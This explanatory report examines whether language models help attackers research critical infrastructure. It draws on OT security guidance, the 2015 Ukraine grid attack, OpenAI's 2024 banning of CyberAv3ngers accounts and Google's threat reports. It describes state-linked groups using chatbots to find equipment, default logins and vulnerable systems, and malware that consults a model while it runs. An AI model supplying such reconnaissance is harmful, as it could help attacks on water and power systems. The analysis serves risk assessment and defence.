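# Language models as reconnaissance aids for attacks on critical infrastructure: what is known and what is speculative

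## What attackers must learn about industrial systems, and what uplift means

In computer security, reconnaissance means learning about a target before acting against it. Someone who wants to disrupt a water utility or a power company has to find out who runs the equipment, what it is, how to reach it and what changing its settings would do. Until a few years ago, attackers did all the reading themselves, using search engines, public documents and anything they had obtained in earlier break-ins. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do some of the reading. Whether this makes attacks on critical infrastructure easier, and for whom, depends on what there is to learn and how well people could already learn it without a model.

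### Operational technology and its boundary with the office

An organisation's information technology (IT) is its office computers, servers and networks. Its operational technology (OT) is the computers and devices that monitor and run physical processes, such as pumping water or switching power. The 2023 *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* from NIST, the US standards agency, explains OT through the control loop. A sensor measures a physical property and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a target value, called a set point, and sends a command to an actuator, such as a valve, breaker or motor. In a water tower, the sensor might measure the level in the tank, and the controller would start a pump when the level fell too low. The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small, rugged computer that engineers program for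 its particular job.

OT logic acts directly on the physical world, so a fault can injure people or damage the environment, whereas a fault in an office system may lose a record or delay a payment. Operators therefore tend to put safety first, then the integrity and availability of OT, ahead of confidentiality. NIST also notes that OT often runs operating systems and applications that ordinary IT staff would find unusual. Intruders whose experience is with office networks would presumably find them unusual too.

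OT networks used to be isolated from other networks. Companies then connected them to their office networks and to outside suppliers, to collect production data and let engineers work remotely. NIST recommends a buffer zone between the corporate and OT networks, with firewalls that stop traffic from passing directly between them, and separate logins on each side. But in *Launched* (2026), the announcement of its yearly review, the industrial security company Dragos reports poor separation of IT and OT in 81% of its assessments. Dragos sells OT security, and its clients are not a random sample of industry, so the figure is better evidence that the problem is common than of exactly how common it is.

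### Entering a network and preparing a physical effect

*The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* (Assante and Lee, 2015) divides an industrial attack into two stages. In Stage 1, which resembles espionage, the attackers study the organisation from outside, get into a network and gather information about the control system and the process it runs. In Stage 2, which may begin months later, they use that information to develop an attack that will have a physical effect at one specific installation, and they test it on similar equipment before using it.

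Assante and Lee added the second stage because an intruder can break into a control system without knowing how to produce a chosen result. Engineers design each installation for its own process, and the consequences of a change depend on that design and on the installation's safety systems. Interrupting a control system is much easier than manipulating the process in a planned way, and an attack that the intruder can repeat is harder still.

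Their two case studies show that Stage 1 can cover many targets with fairly little effort on each, while a full Stage 2, at least in one case, took a great deal of effort against a single target. The malware Havex collected information from thousands of industrial sites over at least three years, and when Assante and Lee wrote, nobody had documented any Stage 2 activity by the group behind it. Stuxnet, the malware that reportedly destroyed centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, went through both stages against that one facility. Investigators believed that its makers had collected data for years and came to know the control system at least as well as the engineers on site.

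Attackers can sometimes skip Stage 1, either because an operator has connected control equipment directly to the internet or because the attackers have already broken into a supplier that holds the information they need. They may do most of their research on such targets from outside.

More recent evidence suggests that interest in Stage 2 is growing. Dragos reports that one group mapped control loops at US sites between March and July 2025. It reports that another, which it calls VOLTZITE, reached Stage 2 capability by taking configuration files and alarm data and investigating what makes a process stop. Dragos's announcement attributes none of this to language models, which suggests that capable groups were learning about industrial processes by other means.

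### Four kinds of target knowledge

The things an attacker might want to learn differ a good deal in how easily an outsider can look them up.

| Kind of knowledge | Examples | Usually public? |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations and equipment | Who supplies a town's water; what sort of control equipment the utility runs | Largely |
| Reach from outside | Which devices or remote-access services answer from the internet | In part |
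| Internal arrangement | How the networks connect; who has access to what | Rarely |
| Process knowledge | What a change to the controls would physically do at this plant | General principles yes, the particular plant rarely |

Organisations disclose a lot about their equipment in the course of ordinary business. *Control System Defense*, a 2022 advisory by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency, warns owners that much information about control systems and their designs is public, and that tenders and job advertisements can reveal components. Much of this information was on the open web before people could use chatbots to read it.

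Specialised search services list devices that are reachable from the public internet, so anyone can find a device that its own operator may not know is there. The set of reachable devices changes as operators add and remove connections, so a model's training data is of little use for identifying them, and a current source is needed.

Most information about how a network is arranged internally is in the organisation's own files. *Creating and maintaining a definitive view of your Operational Technology (OT) Architecture*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in 2025, sorts this material into design information, business information, identity and authorisation data, operational data, and assessments of cyber and safety risks. Only the business information, such as service areas and supplier contracts, is likely to be public to any great extent. The NCSC advises owners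 to combine all five kinds of information in one accurate record, but warns that this record becomes a high-value target.

CISA points out, as do Assante and Lee, that engineering documents often sit on corporate networks, where an intruder can read them without touching any industrial equipment. Reconnaissance therefore continues after a break-in, when the intruder may have more documents than anyone has time to read.

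Process knowledge is the hardest of the four to get from outside. A textbook can explain how chlorination works, but not how a particular treatment plant has arranged it or which alarm would sound first. In *On the Significance of Process Comprehension for Conducting Targeted ICS Attacks*, Green, Krotofil and Abbasi (2017) used a testbed, a working model of an industrial system, to show what an attacker would have to obtain, collate and comprehend before manipulating a process in a targeted way without detection. They found it hard to believe that someone with limited resources could do this with public tools alone. Language models somewhat weaken that argument because they can help an attacker collate and comprehend information. But a model can only guess at facts about a plant that are in no document the attacker holds.

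Attackers can damage a plant without understanding it. In December 2025 the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) announced a joint advisory with the US and other partners on pro-Russian hacktivists, politically motivated hackers who had gained access to OT devices with unsophisticated methods. These groups often misunderstand the processes they try to disrupt, and the agency thought that this made unintended physical damage more likely. The advisory, as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, says that they "cannot accurately anticipate actual impact" but had still caused harm. An attacker needs process knowledge to cause a particular effect and avoid notice, but access may be enough to break something. A language model could therefore matter even if it taught nobody anything about industrial processes, as long as it helped people find equipment they could reach.

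### What a language model could add to a search engine

A search engine returns pages that the reader must choose among, open, translate if necessary and interpret. A language model can do some of this work. It can recall facts from its training text without a search, read a long manual, translate it, summarise it, and explain an unfamiliar device at the reader's level. A model with web access can also do the searching. Engineers want the same help. *IndustrialKnowEval* (2026), a test of 18 models on industrial knowledge, lists fault diagnosis and the analysis of industrial documents among the ordinary uses. A question about how a controller works may look much the same whether an engineer or an attacker asks it.

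Models may help attackers most by combining documents. The NCSC warns of an aggregation risk, in which pieces of information that reveal little separately can together let an attacker do something no single piece would allow. Combining them used to take patience and some expertise, and a model may reduce the need for both. Old documents are useful too, because industrial equipment stays in service for a long time and facts about it remain useful for longer than facts about office systems.

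But over that long service life, plants often come to differ from their original designs, so the NCSC tells owners to have their own engineers check old documents. An outsider cannot do this. A model could read a genuine design document perfectly and still describe the plant inaccurately because the plant has since changed.

Models can also make errors that are hard for a newcomer to notice. *CyberCertBench* (2026), a set of multiple-choice tests drawn from professional certification exams, starts from the observation that OT security and vendor-specific details are sparser in training text than general IT knowledge. Models may therefore be worst at recalling the details that distinguish one installation from another, and may fill the gaps with what is typical of such plants. Giving the model the right manual should help, if the user has it and knows it is the right one.

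*Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), an experiment on shopping, gives some idea of how such errors are distributed. Researchers randomly assigned people to use ordinary search or a tool built on a language model. People with the model tended to be quick and accurate. Their times varied less than the search group's, but their accuracy varied more, mostly because of one deliberately difficult question. Models have improved enormously since 2023, so the error rates are out of date. The uneven pattern is still worth looking for, because users who usually get the right answer have little reason to suspect a wrong one.

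### Measuring uplift

Uplift is the improvement in success, speed or reach that a tool gives over what the same person could do without it. For success, the definition is a difference between two probabilities:

uplift = P(success with model and search) − P(success with search alone)

If 20 in 100 people complete a research task with search alone, and 30 in 100 complete it with search and a model, the uplift is 10 percentage points. Speed is measured separately, as the time the task takes with search alone divided by the time it takes with both. A ratio of 5 means the task takes a fifth as long with the model.

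Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, likewise define harmful uplift as what a model adds beyond conventional tools, but they prefer to divide the score with the model by the score without it. In the example above, the ratio is 1.5. The choice affects how alarming a result looks, because a rise from 1 success in 100 to 2 in 100 is a ratio of 2 but a difference of only one percentage point. If nobody succeeds with search alone, the ratio is infinite, which they treat as a flag for a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. In a small study, though, a score of zero may only mean that the few people who would have succeeded were not in the sample.

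Time ratios also have a weakness, because they usually cover only the people who finish. If a model lets less skilled people complete a task they would otherwise have abandoned, those people may be slow, and the average time could go up even though the model helped.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support. Uplift as defined here can be zero, or negative if the model misleads people.

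Measured uplift depends as much on the baseline, the tools and information available in the comparison condition, as on the model. Vaccaro and colleagues complain that red-team reports, in which testers try to draw harmful output from a model, rarely establish what a motivated person could have done with web search. They recommend comparing people with ordinary tools, the model alone, and people with the model. The model-only condition shows whether the person added anything to the model's answer. RAND, a US research organisation, has since run a randomised trial of AI help for attackers. Such trials have to use safe stand-ins for the harmful task, and success on a stand-in may be a poor predictor of success on the real task.

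Even a reliable measurement of faster research does not give the effect on a whole attack. Let p be the share of a campaign's time that goes on research, and let s be the number of times faster the research becomes. The campaign then takes (1 − p) + p/s of its former time, so its overall speed-up is

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If research takes 5% of the campaign's time and becomes five times faster, the new duration is 0.95 + 0.01 = 0.96 of the old one, so the campaign goes about 1.04 times faster. If research takes 50%, the new duration is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 of the old one, and the campaign goes about 1.67 times faster. Instant research would raise the speed-ups only to about 1.05 and 2, because everything else would still take the same time.

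The percentages are illustrative, but Assante and Lee's account suggests where real campaigns might fall. Research done from outside the target would be a small share of an operation like Stuxnet, which involved years of collection inside the target and long development, but it could be a large share of an opportunistic attack on a device left open to the internet. The formula also assumes that research comes before the remaining work, whereas CISA observes that attackers sometimes do several kinds of work at once and return to earlier steps. Saving time on research done in parallel with other work may not shorten the campaign at all. Better research could also shorten it by more than the formula predicts, if it prevents a failed attempt.

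Faster research may also change who tries and how many targets they consider, and the formula accounts for neither. If a campaign takes 100 days, including 5 of research, an attacker who wanted to study ten organisations before choosing one would need 50 days of research and 145 days in total. A fivefold research speed-up cuts these to 10 and 105, making the whole campaign about 1.38 times faster, compared with 1.04 times for a single target. Someone else might have given up during five days of research but would persist for one, and the formula can't measure that change because there is no earlier campaign to compare with.

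## What public sources revealed before language models

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US federal agencies removed maps and databases from their websites because terrorists might use them to plan another attack. They made these decisions in a hurry, with little guidance on which information was dangerous. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produces maps and satellite imagery for the US government, then asked RAND whether the public data would help someone attack a power plant, a dam or another important site. RAND's resulting report, *Mapping the Risks*, was published in 2004, 18 years before ChatGPT, and describes in detail what an attacker could learn from public sources at the time.

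### RAND's review of 629 federal datasets

One group of RAND analysts worked through a series of imagined attacks and considered what the attackers would need to know. Another group searched more than 5,000 federal websites and found 465 programmes, offices and initiatives that released geospatial information, meaning information about where things are and what is there. From these they picked 629 datasets for closer study, deliberately choosing the ones that looked most likely to contain sensitive details rather than a random sample. About three in ten of the datasets concerned energy or water.

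Experts on maps initially judged 493 of the datasets potentially relevant to an attacker, before discussing them with RAND's experts on targeting. The two groups then rated together how useful each dataset would be. None received the top rating, which was for information an attack could not go ahead without. Only 36 received the next rating, for information that might be useful but was not necessary.

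The analysts then rated how easily an attacker could get the same information elsewhere. They sampled more than 300 sources outside the federal government, including companies, universities and local authorities, and considered whether someone could learn it by visiting the site. Only four datasets were both useful and hard to replace.

| RAND's assessment | Datasets | Share of the 629 |
|---|---|---|
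| Looked relevant at first glance | 493 | 78.4% |
| Potentially useful to an attacker | 36 | 5.7% |
| Both useful and hard to find elsewhere | 4 | 0.6% |
| Essential to an attack | 0 | 0% |

Agencies had already withdrawn those four datasets or put them behind passwords. They had also withdrawn 35 others that RAND did not consider significant, so about nine in ten of the withdrawals RAND identified had probably done little for security. RAND accepted that these withdrawals might have been prudent at the time but advised the agencies to reconsider them.

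All these ratings are judgements by RAND's staff, and passwords kept the analysts from opening two of the four most sensitive datasets. The press release, RAND's *Publicly Available Federal Geospatial Information of Little Unique Use to Terrorists* (2004), also overgeneralizes the result by applying the figure of less than 1% to federal websites and databases in general. The team rated only datasets it had picked because they looked sensitive, so the share across all federal data is presumably lower still. In the full study, RAND said it could not rule out that federal data gives attackers some special benefit.

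RAND also considered mainly physical attacks. It did not examine what an outsider could learn about a utility's computer networks, and its study predates search services for finding internet-connected devices. The 0.6% figure therefore can't be applied to attacks on operational technology. RAND's distinction between choosing a target and planning an attack is easier to apply to them. It found plenty of public information for choosing and locating targets, but little of the detailed, current information, such as internal layout and security practices, that an attacker would need to plan an attack on a particular site.

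### Why it matters whether a fact is available elsewhere

If a power station's address is on every road map, removing it from a government website doesn't keep it from an attacker. A dataset's contribution, like a model's uplift, can be measured by what it adds to the other available sources. That contribution is close to zero where good substitutes exist, however alarming the dataset looks on its own. RAND thought 36 datasets would be useful to an attacker, and 32 of them had such substitutes.

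RAND warned that withholding such information could create a "false sense of security" and divert effort from better protection. Withholding it would also inconvenience the people agencies had published it for. Sailors need charts that show offshore platforms so they can avoid them, and emergency planners need to know about nearby hazardous sites.

Substitute information does not have to be as good as the original, because attackers can usually choose another target or settle for a cruder result. They seldom depend on any one fact, so RAND expected restricting geospatial information to have minimal effect on whether they could strike. It did think some information was worth protecting, chiefly details of a site's interior and security, and weak points in a network that are not obvious from outside.

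Applying this test to one dataset at a time has two problems. First, if two agencies publish the same fact, withdrawing either copy alone would change nothing, although withdrawing both might. Second, a fact can be available elsewhere but hard to get. RAND's middle rating for availability covered information that was harder to reach or took more analysis to derive. A patient professional would do that work, but an amateur might give up without a more convenient version.

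If a chatbot correctly names the company that supplied a utility's controllers, and the utility's own tender documents already name it, the chatbot has revealed nothing new. It may still have saved the user a few hours of searching.

### Combining harmless facts

RAND's study excluded new information that someone might create by combining data from different sources, and RAND said its results did not rule out this possibility. This leaves room for a serious objection based on the aggregation risk that the NCSC warns of. A collection may reveal something that nobody has published, even if every fact in it is easy to find elsewhere.

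Lawyers and intelligence officials use the term "mosaic theory" for the idea that pieces of information are worth more together than separately. David Pozen (2005), in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act*, describes this as a basic precept of intelligence gathering and explains that the added value comes from seeing how the pieces are related.

In 2015 Durairajan, Barford and colleagues mapped the long-distance fibre-optic network of the United States. They began with maps from large internet and cable companies and improved them with public records from federal, state and municipal agencies. Companies often run their cables through the same conduits because laying new routes is expensive. A company's map of its own network does not show who else uses a conduit, so the amount of sharing becomes visible only when someone combines the maps. According to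 the Internet Hall of Fame's *113,000 Miles of Cable Power the U.S. Internet* (2016), no comprehensive map of these cables had been available before.

An earlier project by Sean Gorman, a doctoral student at George Mason University, caused more alarm. Gorman used public information to map US infrastructure and identify where it might break down. None of his material was classified, according to *On the Map* in the university's magazine, Mason Spirit. Richard Clarke, who had recently left his post as the White House's cyberterrorism chief, told the Washington Post in 2003 that Gorman should hand in his dissertation, get his grade and burn it. beSpacific's *Dissertation Raises Post 9/11 Security Concerns* quotes the remark.

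These projects are good evidence that people can combine public records into information that no single record contains, but weaker evidence that the result would help an attacker. Clarke's reaction shows that an experienced official was worried, but it doesn't establish what someone could do with the map. University researchers carried out both projects, and they knew what to look for and how to reconcile records that disagreed. Their maps show where infrastructure runs and how it connects, but not how the equipment at a particular site behaves.

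RAND's own results give the objection limited support. Thirteen of its 36 useful datasets were what it called analytic tools, many of which combined different kinds of information so that users could compare sites. RAND thought these tools might help an attacker choose a target, but that people could reproduce most of them with simple analysis of other sources.

The mosaic theory is too easy to invoke. An official can suggest that almost any fact might be the missing piece, and nobody outside the agency can show otherwise. Pozen considered the theory essentially valid but criticised agencies for applying it in unfalsifiable ways. In *The Mosaic Theory*, the lawyer Jameel Jaffer (2010) also regards it as uncontroversial as a statement of fact, but observes that people usually offer it as an argument. RAND advised considering how attackers might specifically use the pieces. That seems right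 for language models too, because a claim that a model makes harmless facts dangerous is hard to assess until someone says which facts, and what an attacker could do by combining them.

### What attackers had to learn from inside

Combining public facts helps attackers only if the facts they need are public. On 23 December 2015, a cyber attack cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers of three regional distribution companies in Ukraine. It was the first publicly acknowledged cyber attack to cause a power cut. The companies restored supply within hours. The US government later attributed the attack to Russian state hackers.

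Assante and Lee helped to write SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016). SANS is a security training organisation, and E-ISAC shares information about threats among North American electricity companies. The report found that some of what the attackers needed was already public. Suppliers had posted details of the equipment online, and an outsider could find out which firms had provided the Ukrainian companies' grid management software.

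The attackers who cut power in Ukraine in December 2015 appear to have entered the electricity companies' networks more than six months earlier. SANS and E-ISAC judged that their greatest strength was their ability to do long-term reconnaissance, more than their tools or technical expertise. Each company used a different grid management system, so the attackers had to learn three systems. They then struck all three companies within half an hour.

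The evidence for this reconnaissance is mostly indirect. SANS and E-ISAC knew of no reports that anyone had observed it before the attackers targeted the companies, and could not establish why the attackers chose these three. They inferred it from how well the attackers coordinated the operation and handled unfamiliar systems. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* reports that a US government team interviewed staff at six Ukrainian organisations and concluded that the attack "probably" followed extensive reconnaissance of the victims' networks. The team could not review the technical evidence for itself.

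The attackers had six months of access, but they may have spent some of that time developing and testing their attack, or waiting for a suitable date, rather than studying their target. They very likely learned important things from inside, but nobody can say how much of their knowledge came from there.

Green and colleagues explain why an attacker might need such access. On their testbed, no single source gave a complete picture of the process, even to someone already inside the network. They argue that piecing one together takes specialised knowledge that is not easy to obtain from public sources, so people often acquire it by working in real facilities.

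What an attacker learns about one plant may also be of limited use at another. Two water treatment works can do the same job at different scales and with equipment of different makes and ages, so their processes will differ. Green and colleagues therefore expect attackers to need new process knowledge for each facility, even if they can reuse their technical methods.

This argument concerns attackers who want to manipulate a process in a chosen way without the operators noticing. Green and colleagues think that an attacker without detailed knowledge is unlikely to achieve more than disruption that operators detect immediately. The Ukrainian attack fell between these two cases, because the attackers planned it carefully but caused a power cut, which is impossible to hide. Even this seems to have required long access to the networks.

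Green and colleagues worked with one small testbed, which they had built to be easy to follow. They used it to show what sorts of information an attacker would need, but they did not measure how long an outsider would take to find or understand it. Their doubts about what poorly resourced attackers could manage are expert opinion from before chatbots could explain engineering documents.

### What this baseline implies for language models

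A model trained on public text most plausibly helps by saving people effort in finding information they could already obtain. It saves a minute or two on an address in the phone book, but should save more on facts that someone would otherwise have to piece together from several documents, including some facts that RAND counted as available elsewhere.

A model could also save attackers considerable effort in acquiring general engineering knowledge. RAND noted that much of the information for planning an attack comes from engineering textbooks, trade journals and people who know how a type of plant operates. Few attackers have such a person to ask, but a model can replace the textbook and, to some extent, the expert.

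The attackers in Ukraine would still have had to get inside the networks to learn unpublished facts. A model might then have helped them understand what they found, and perhaps shortened the six months. The public accounts do not establish how much of that time they spent reading and working things out, so it is unclear how much time a model could have saved.

When investigators find that an attacker asked a chatbot about a utility and got an accurate answer, they cannot conclude from that alone that the model provided uplift. They would also need to know whether an ordinary search would have produced the answer, how long it would have taken, and whether this attacker would have persisted.

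## The Iranian accounts OpenAI closed in 2024

In October 2024, OpenAI announced that it had banned ChatGPT accounts apparently belonging to CyberAv3ngers, a group that US authorities link to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The group had previously attacked controllers at water utilities, and its members had used the accounts to ask about industrial equipment. It was the first well-documented case of such a group using a chatbot for research. OpenAI judged that the group had gained very little, but published only part of the evidence needed to check this.

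### The February 2024 disclosures

Eight months earlier, OpenAI and Microsoft had announced the closure of accounts belonging to five other state-linked groups, two from China and one each from Iran, North Korea and Russia. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) proposed nine labels for the ways attackers might use language models, including "LLM-informed reconnaissance", which it defined as using the models to gather "actionable intelligence on technologies and potential vulnerabilities".

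Microsoft applied this label fairly loosely, to four of the five groups. The Russian group had asked about satellite communications and radar imaging, possibly in connection with the war in Ukraine. The North Korean group had looked for think tanks and experts on North Korea, though the label refers to technologies and vulnerabilities. One Chinese group had asked about varied subjects, including intelligence agencies and notable individuals, and Microsoft compared its questions to ordinary use of a search engine. The label therefore describes what someone asked about, but not whether the answer was useful.

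Microsoft did not mention any of the five asking about industrial control systems. It described AI as "another productivity tool" for attackers, and said its research with OpenAI had identified no significant attacks using the models they monitored closely. OpenAI said in a companion post, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), that GPT-4, then its leading model, offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious cyber tasks beyond what people could already do without AI. It used almost the same words about CyberAv3ngers in October.

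### What CyberAv3ngers had already done

The name CyberAv3ngers appears on social media and on the screens of hacked equipment. According to CyberScoop's *U.S. government sanctions Iranian officials over Pennsylvania water facility hack*, the US Treasury attributes the group's best-known attack to the Cyber-Electronic Command of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, which used the name as a cover. The Treasury sanctioned six of the command's officials in early 2024.

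The FBI, CISA and other agencies describe the group's attacks in *IRGC-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit PLCs in Multiple Sectors* (2023), an advisory they updated a year later. Between November 2023 and January 2024 the group broke into at least 75 controllers, including at least 34 in the US water sector. The controllers were Israeli-made, and their owners had connected them to the internet with a factory-set password or none at all. The attackers stopped the controllers from working as intended and displayed an anti-Israel message on their screens.

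The physical consequences varied. The Record's *OpenAI disrupts 20 campaigns to misuse its tech* reports that the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, had to take systems offline and run its equipment manually. The Treasury said this operation "did not disrupt any critical services", in a statement quoted in SC Media's *Iranian officials behind water system attacks sanctioned*. In County Mayo, Ireland, people lost water for two days.

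SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Says Iranian Hackers Used ChatGPT to Plan ICS Attacks* describes these attacks as unsophisticated. The updated advisory portrays the attackers as somewhat more capable, because they adapted their work to several types of device and made it harder for owners to regain control. The agencies also found that several of the group's claims to have broken into Israeli infrastructure were false.

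The agencies' account of the attacks does not mention AI. The attackers might still have used it, since ChatGPT had been available for a year and chatbot conversations would leave no trace on a water utility's controller. But the methods the agencies describe did not require it. Any estimate of what ChatGPT later added must account for the group's existing ability to find exposed controllers in large numbers and disrupt them.

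### What the group asked about

*CyberAv3ngers* (2024), OpenAI's account of the case, says that much of the activity was reconnaissance and that the users asked for information "an attacker would have historically retrieved via a search engine". OpenAI published 17 example requests and put six under Microsoft's label. Those six were about companies and equipment in particular places, how industrial devices communicate, default logins and publicly known software flaws. In the other 11, the users wanted help with code, looking for flaws, hiding malware or deciding what to do on a computer after breaking into it.

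These requests cover only some of the four kinds of knowledge that an attacker might want about a target.

| Kind of knowledge | Requests that OpenAI reported |
|---|---|
| Organisations and equipment | Electricity companies, their contractors and the equipment in common use |
| Reach from outside | General questions about connections and logins; help with code for finding vulnerable systems |
| Internal arrangement | None about a particular organisation's network |
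| Process knowledge | None |

This pattern fits the group's earlier attacks, which hit many poorly protected devices and required little knowledge of the plants those devices served. It does not suggest that the group was using ChatGPT to plan a precise manipulation of one plant. However, OpenAI chose the examples and did not say how many requests it had seen, so the group may have asked about other things. Questions about how pumps or breakers work would also attract less suspicion than questions about passwords, and could have come from accounts that nobody connected with the group.

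Some of the questions suggested an interest in Jordan and Central Europe. OpenAI says the group's targets are typically associated with Israel, the United States or Ireland, so ChatGPT may have been helping it learn about places it knew less well. Such help would widen the range of places the group could target, even if every fact was public. But OpenAI did not report that the group later attacked anyone in these regions, and the group may have chosen them before it used ChatGPT.

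The conversations were also useful to defenders because they showed that the group was interested in several products that earlier public reports had not linked to it. OpenAI published the names of those products.

### The basis for OpenAI's judgement

OpenAI believed that the conversations had given CyberAv3ngers no "novel capability, resource, or information", and only "limited, incremental capabilities" that the group could already have obtained with publicly available tools that do not use AI. The Record asked the company how it had determined this and got no response.

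OpenAI's February post linked the same phrase to earlier tests of GPT-4 by outside security experts. The *GPT-4* system card, OpenAI's report on the model's abilities and risks, gives the results and states that GPT-4 did not improve on existing tools for reconnaissance. But the experts whose findings it summarises had concentrated on finding and exploiting software flaws and on social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access or information, so their work is weak evidence about how well the model could help someone research a power company.

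OpenAI's full October report, *Influence and cyber operations* (2024), says that attackers' experiments with the company's models had not led to "meaningful breakthroughs" in creating substantially new malware or building large online audiences. It says this was consistent with OpenAI's assessment of a newer model, GPT-4o. OpenAI had rated GPT-4o's cybersecurity risk as low after testing it on 172 tasks from hacking competitions, in which contestants break into deliberately vulnerable systems to find hidden text. A model could fail most of these tasks and still be good at reconnaissance such as listing a country's electricity companies.

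In the October report, OpenAI also reached nearly the same conclusion about two other groups, one Iranian and one suspected to be Chinese, that had used ChatGPT for different purposes. The repetition suggests that the conclusion partly reflects a general view of what its models could do in 2024, although OpenAI may have examined each case carefully and found that it applied. OpenAI was also judging its own product, and it published no comparison with search that outsiders could check.

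### What a provider can and cannot see

An AI company can read the conversations on its own service, so it can learn what an attacker was trying to find out more easily than most investigators can. It can also check whether each fact in the model's answers was available elsewhere. OpenAI was therefore well placed to judge whether ChatGPT had revealed anything new.

OpenAI described the group's requests but not the model's replies, so it is not publicly known which questions ChatGPT answered, whether it answered them correctly, or how often it refused. Microsoft had given slightly more detail in February, when it reported that a model had declined to help one of the Chinese groups write potentially malicious code.

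Checking facts one at a time could also miss anything the model revealed by combining them, and OpenAI did not say whether it had looked for this. But the examples it published sound like requests for simple lists, which a competent researcher could probably have compiled without AI.

OpenAI knew much less about what happened outside the conversations. It said that attackers mostly used its models in an "intermediate phase", after acquiring basics such as email addresses but before releasing finished products such as malware. A provider cannot normally see whether someone used an answer in an attack. Investigators at the victim's end might see the attack but have no way to tell that a chatbot had contributed to it. Someone would have to match the two sets of evidence to link a conversation to an attack, and OpenAI did not connect any of the group's questions to a particular break-in.

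OpenAI also found the accounts through a tip-off. It did not say how many there were or how long they had been active. The group may have had other accounts or used other companies' models, and OpenAI could not have counted any help the group got from those.

Above all, the conversations don't show how ChatGPT compared with a search engine. Timestamps can show how long someone spent talking to ChatGPT, but not how long they would have needed without it.

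### Nothing new, but possibly faster

OpenAI's conclusion addresses whether the group could have got the same help elsewhere, but not how much time the group saved. In an invented example, an attacker wants 40 public facts, each of which takes 15 minutes to find with a search engine and 3 minutes with a chatbot. The research takes 10 hours with search and 2 hours with the chatbot, which is five times faster even though the chatbot reveals nothing new. If the attacker also spends 5 minutes checking each of the chatbot's answers, the total rises to 5 hours and 20 minutes, which is only about 1.9 times faster than search. OpenAI published nothing from which anyone could work out the real figures.

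OpenAI's documents suggest that the model probably saved the attackers some time. The GPT-4 system card says that the model "may speed up some aspects of cyber operations", such as summarising stolen data. The October report says that attackers try to use such tools to increase their "efficiency or productivity". It also says that AI tools cut some steps of OpenAI's own investigations from days to minutes, and that staff used ChatGPT to translate and summarise the attackers' conversations. But the investigators were working through large amounts of text, and a model saves more time on that than on a short factual question, so their experience is a poor guide to how much time CyberAv3ngers saved.

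An analysis by the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, also concluded that attackers, especially those short of resources, would probably benefit from models' ability to "speed and scale up" the gathering of public information. This was an informed expectation, not a measurement of any group's work.

CyberAv3ngers probably gained less from the chatbot than a newcomer would have. It had state backing and had already broken into dozens of controllers, so it would probably have gone ahead with its plans without one. A chatbot would most plausibly save such a group a few hours, or perhaps speed up its research on an unfamiliar country. OpenAI's case provides no evidence about how much a chatbot would help newcomers.

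Its evidence is also limited to the models of 2024, which were far weaker than those available two years later. IntelFusions' *Iranian OT hackers add AI to their attack workflow* (2026) reports signs that the same group has since moved from personal chatbot accounts to AI tools on its own infrastructure, though investigators have not confirmed any specific misuse. Sabin's *Iran's hackers are gearing up for AI-powered disruption* (2026) illustrates the time newer models can save by quoting an executive at the industrial security company Claroty, who said the company had used AI to recreate six months of manual research on one maker's equipment in 28 minutes. Repeating research may be easier than doing it for the first time, and Claroty sells protection against such attacks, but a saving anywhere near that size would matter to an attacker.

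## What large samples of misuse show

The CyberAv3ngers case involves one group, which OpenAI found through a tip-off. Larger collections of cases might show how common this kind of research is among people who misuse language models, and how often they are interested in infrastructure. Google has reported regularly since January 2025 on how attackers use AI, including its own model, Gemini. In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes Claude, published an analysis of 832 accounts it had banned. In August Cisco's security research group, Talos, described logs that attackers had left on computers. All three collections include reconnaissance. Anthropic's count of what people did is the most systematic, but its published figures don't give an overall share for reconnaissance or break the cases down by the victims' industry.

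### Google's reports, January 2025 to November 2026

Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) is mainly about government-backed hacking groups. A Google spokesperson told TechTarget, a technology news publisher, that the company did the research during 2024. Google started from groups it already tracked, matched their technical traces with activity on its services, and examined their Gemini prompts, partly with the help of a language model. It found that groups from more than 20 countries had used Gemini, and that Iranian groups used it the most.

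Google listed reconnaissance on likely targets as one of the main uses, along with coding, research on publicly known software flaws, general technical research and help with what to do after breaking in. It did not say how many requests fell under each. It concluded that attackers were "finding productivity gains but not yet developing novel capabilities".

The interest in industrial systems came from North Korean groups, which had researched OT and industrial networks and asked about nuclear power plants in South Korea, including their locations and security. According to Google, Gemini answered the questions about the plants with public facts that "would be easily discoverable in an online search". Google's account is more informative than OpenAI's, which described only CyberAv3ngers' questions. But Google, like OpenAI, was judging its own product, and it did not describe what the groups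 wanted to know about OT.

Google could also compare some questions with known attacks. One North Korean group had asked about organisations it had tried to attack in campaigns Google had already detected. The group was therefore researching real targets, but the research may have come after the attacks and contributed nothing.

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) reported that attackers had started to use malware that consults a language model while it runs. One such program, which Google attributed to Russian state hackers operating against Ukraine, used a model to help it collect documents and information about the infected computer and its network. This is routine reconnaissance after a break-in. Google also described a suspected Chinese attacker who used Gemini to learn about cloud systems and other unfamiliar technology, but gave no example of anyone asking for similar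 help with industrial equipment.

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) has better evidence of what attackers did with their research. One unidentified attacker used Gemini to look for email addresses and account details, and soon afterwards targeted all of those accounts with phishing (deceptive messages meant to steal information or gain access). Google saw both the research and its use, while OpenAI had not seen both in the case of CyberAv3ngers. A Chinese group also compiled information about people in Pakistan and later added similar targets to its campaign, but Google saw no attack that followed directly from the research. Google still reported no breakthrough in what state-backed groups could do.

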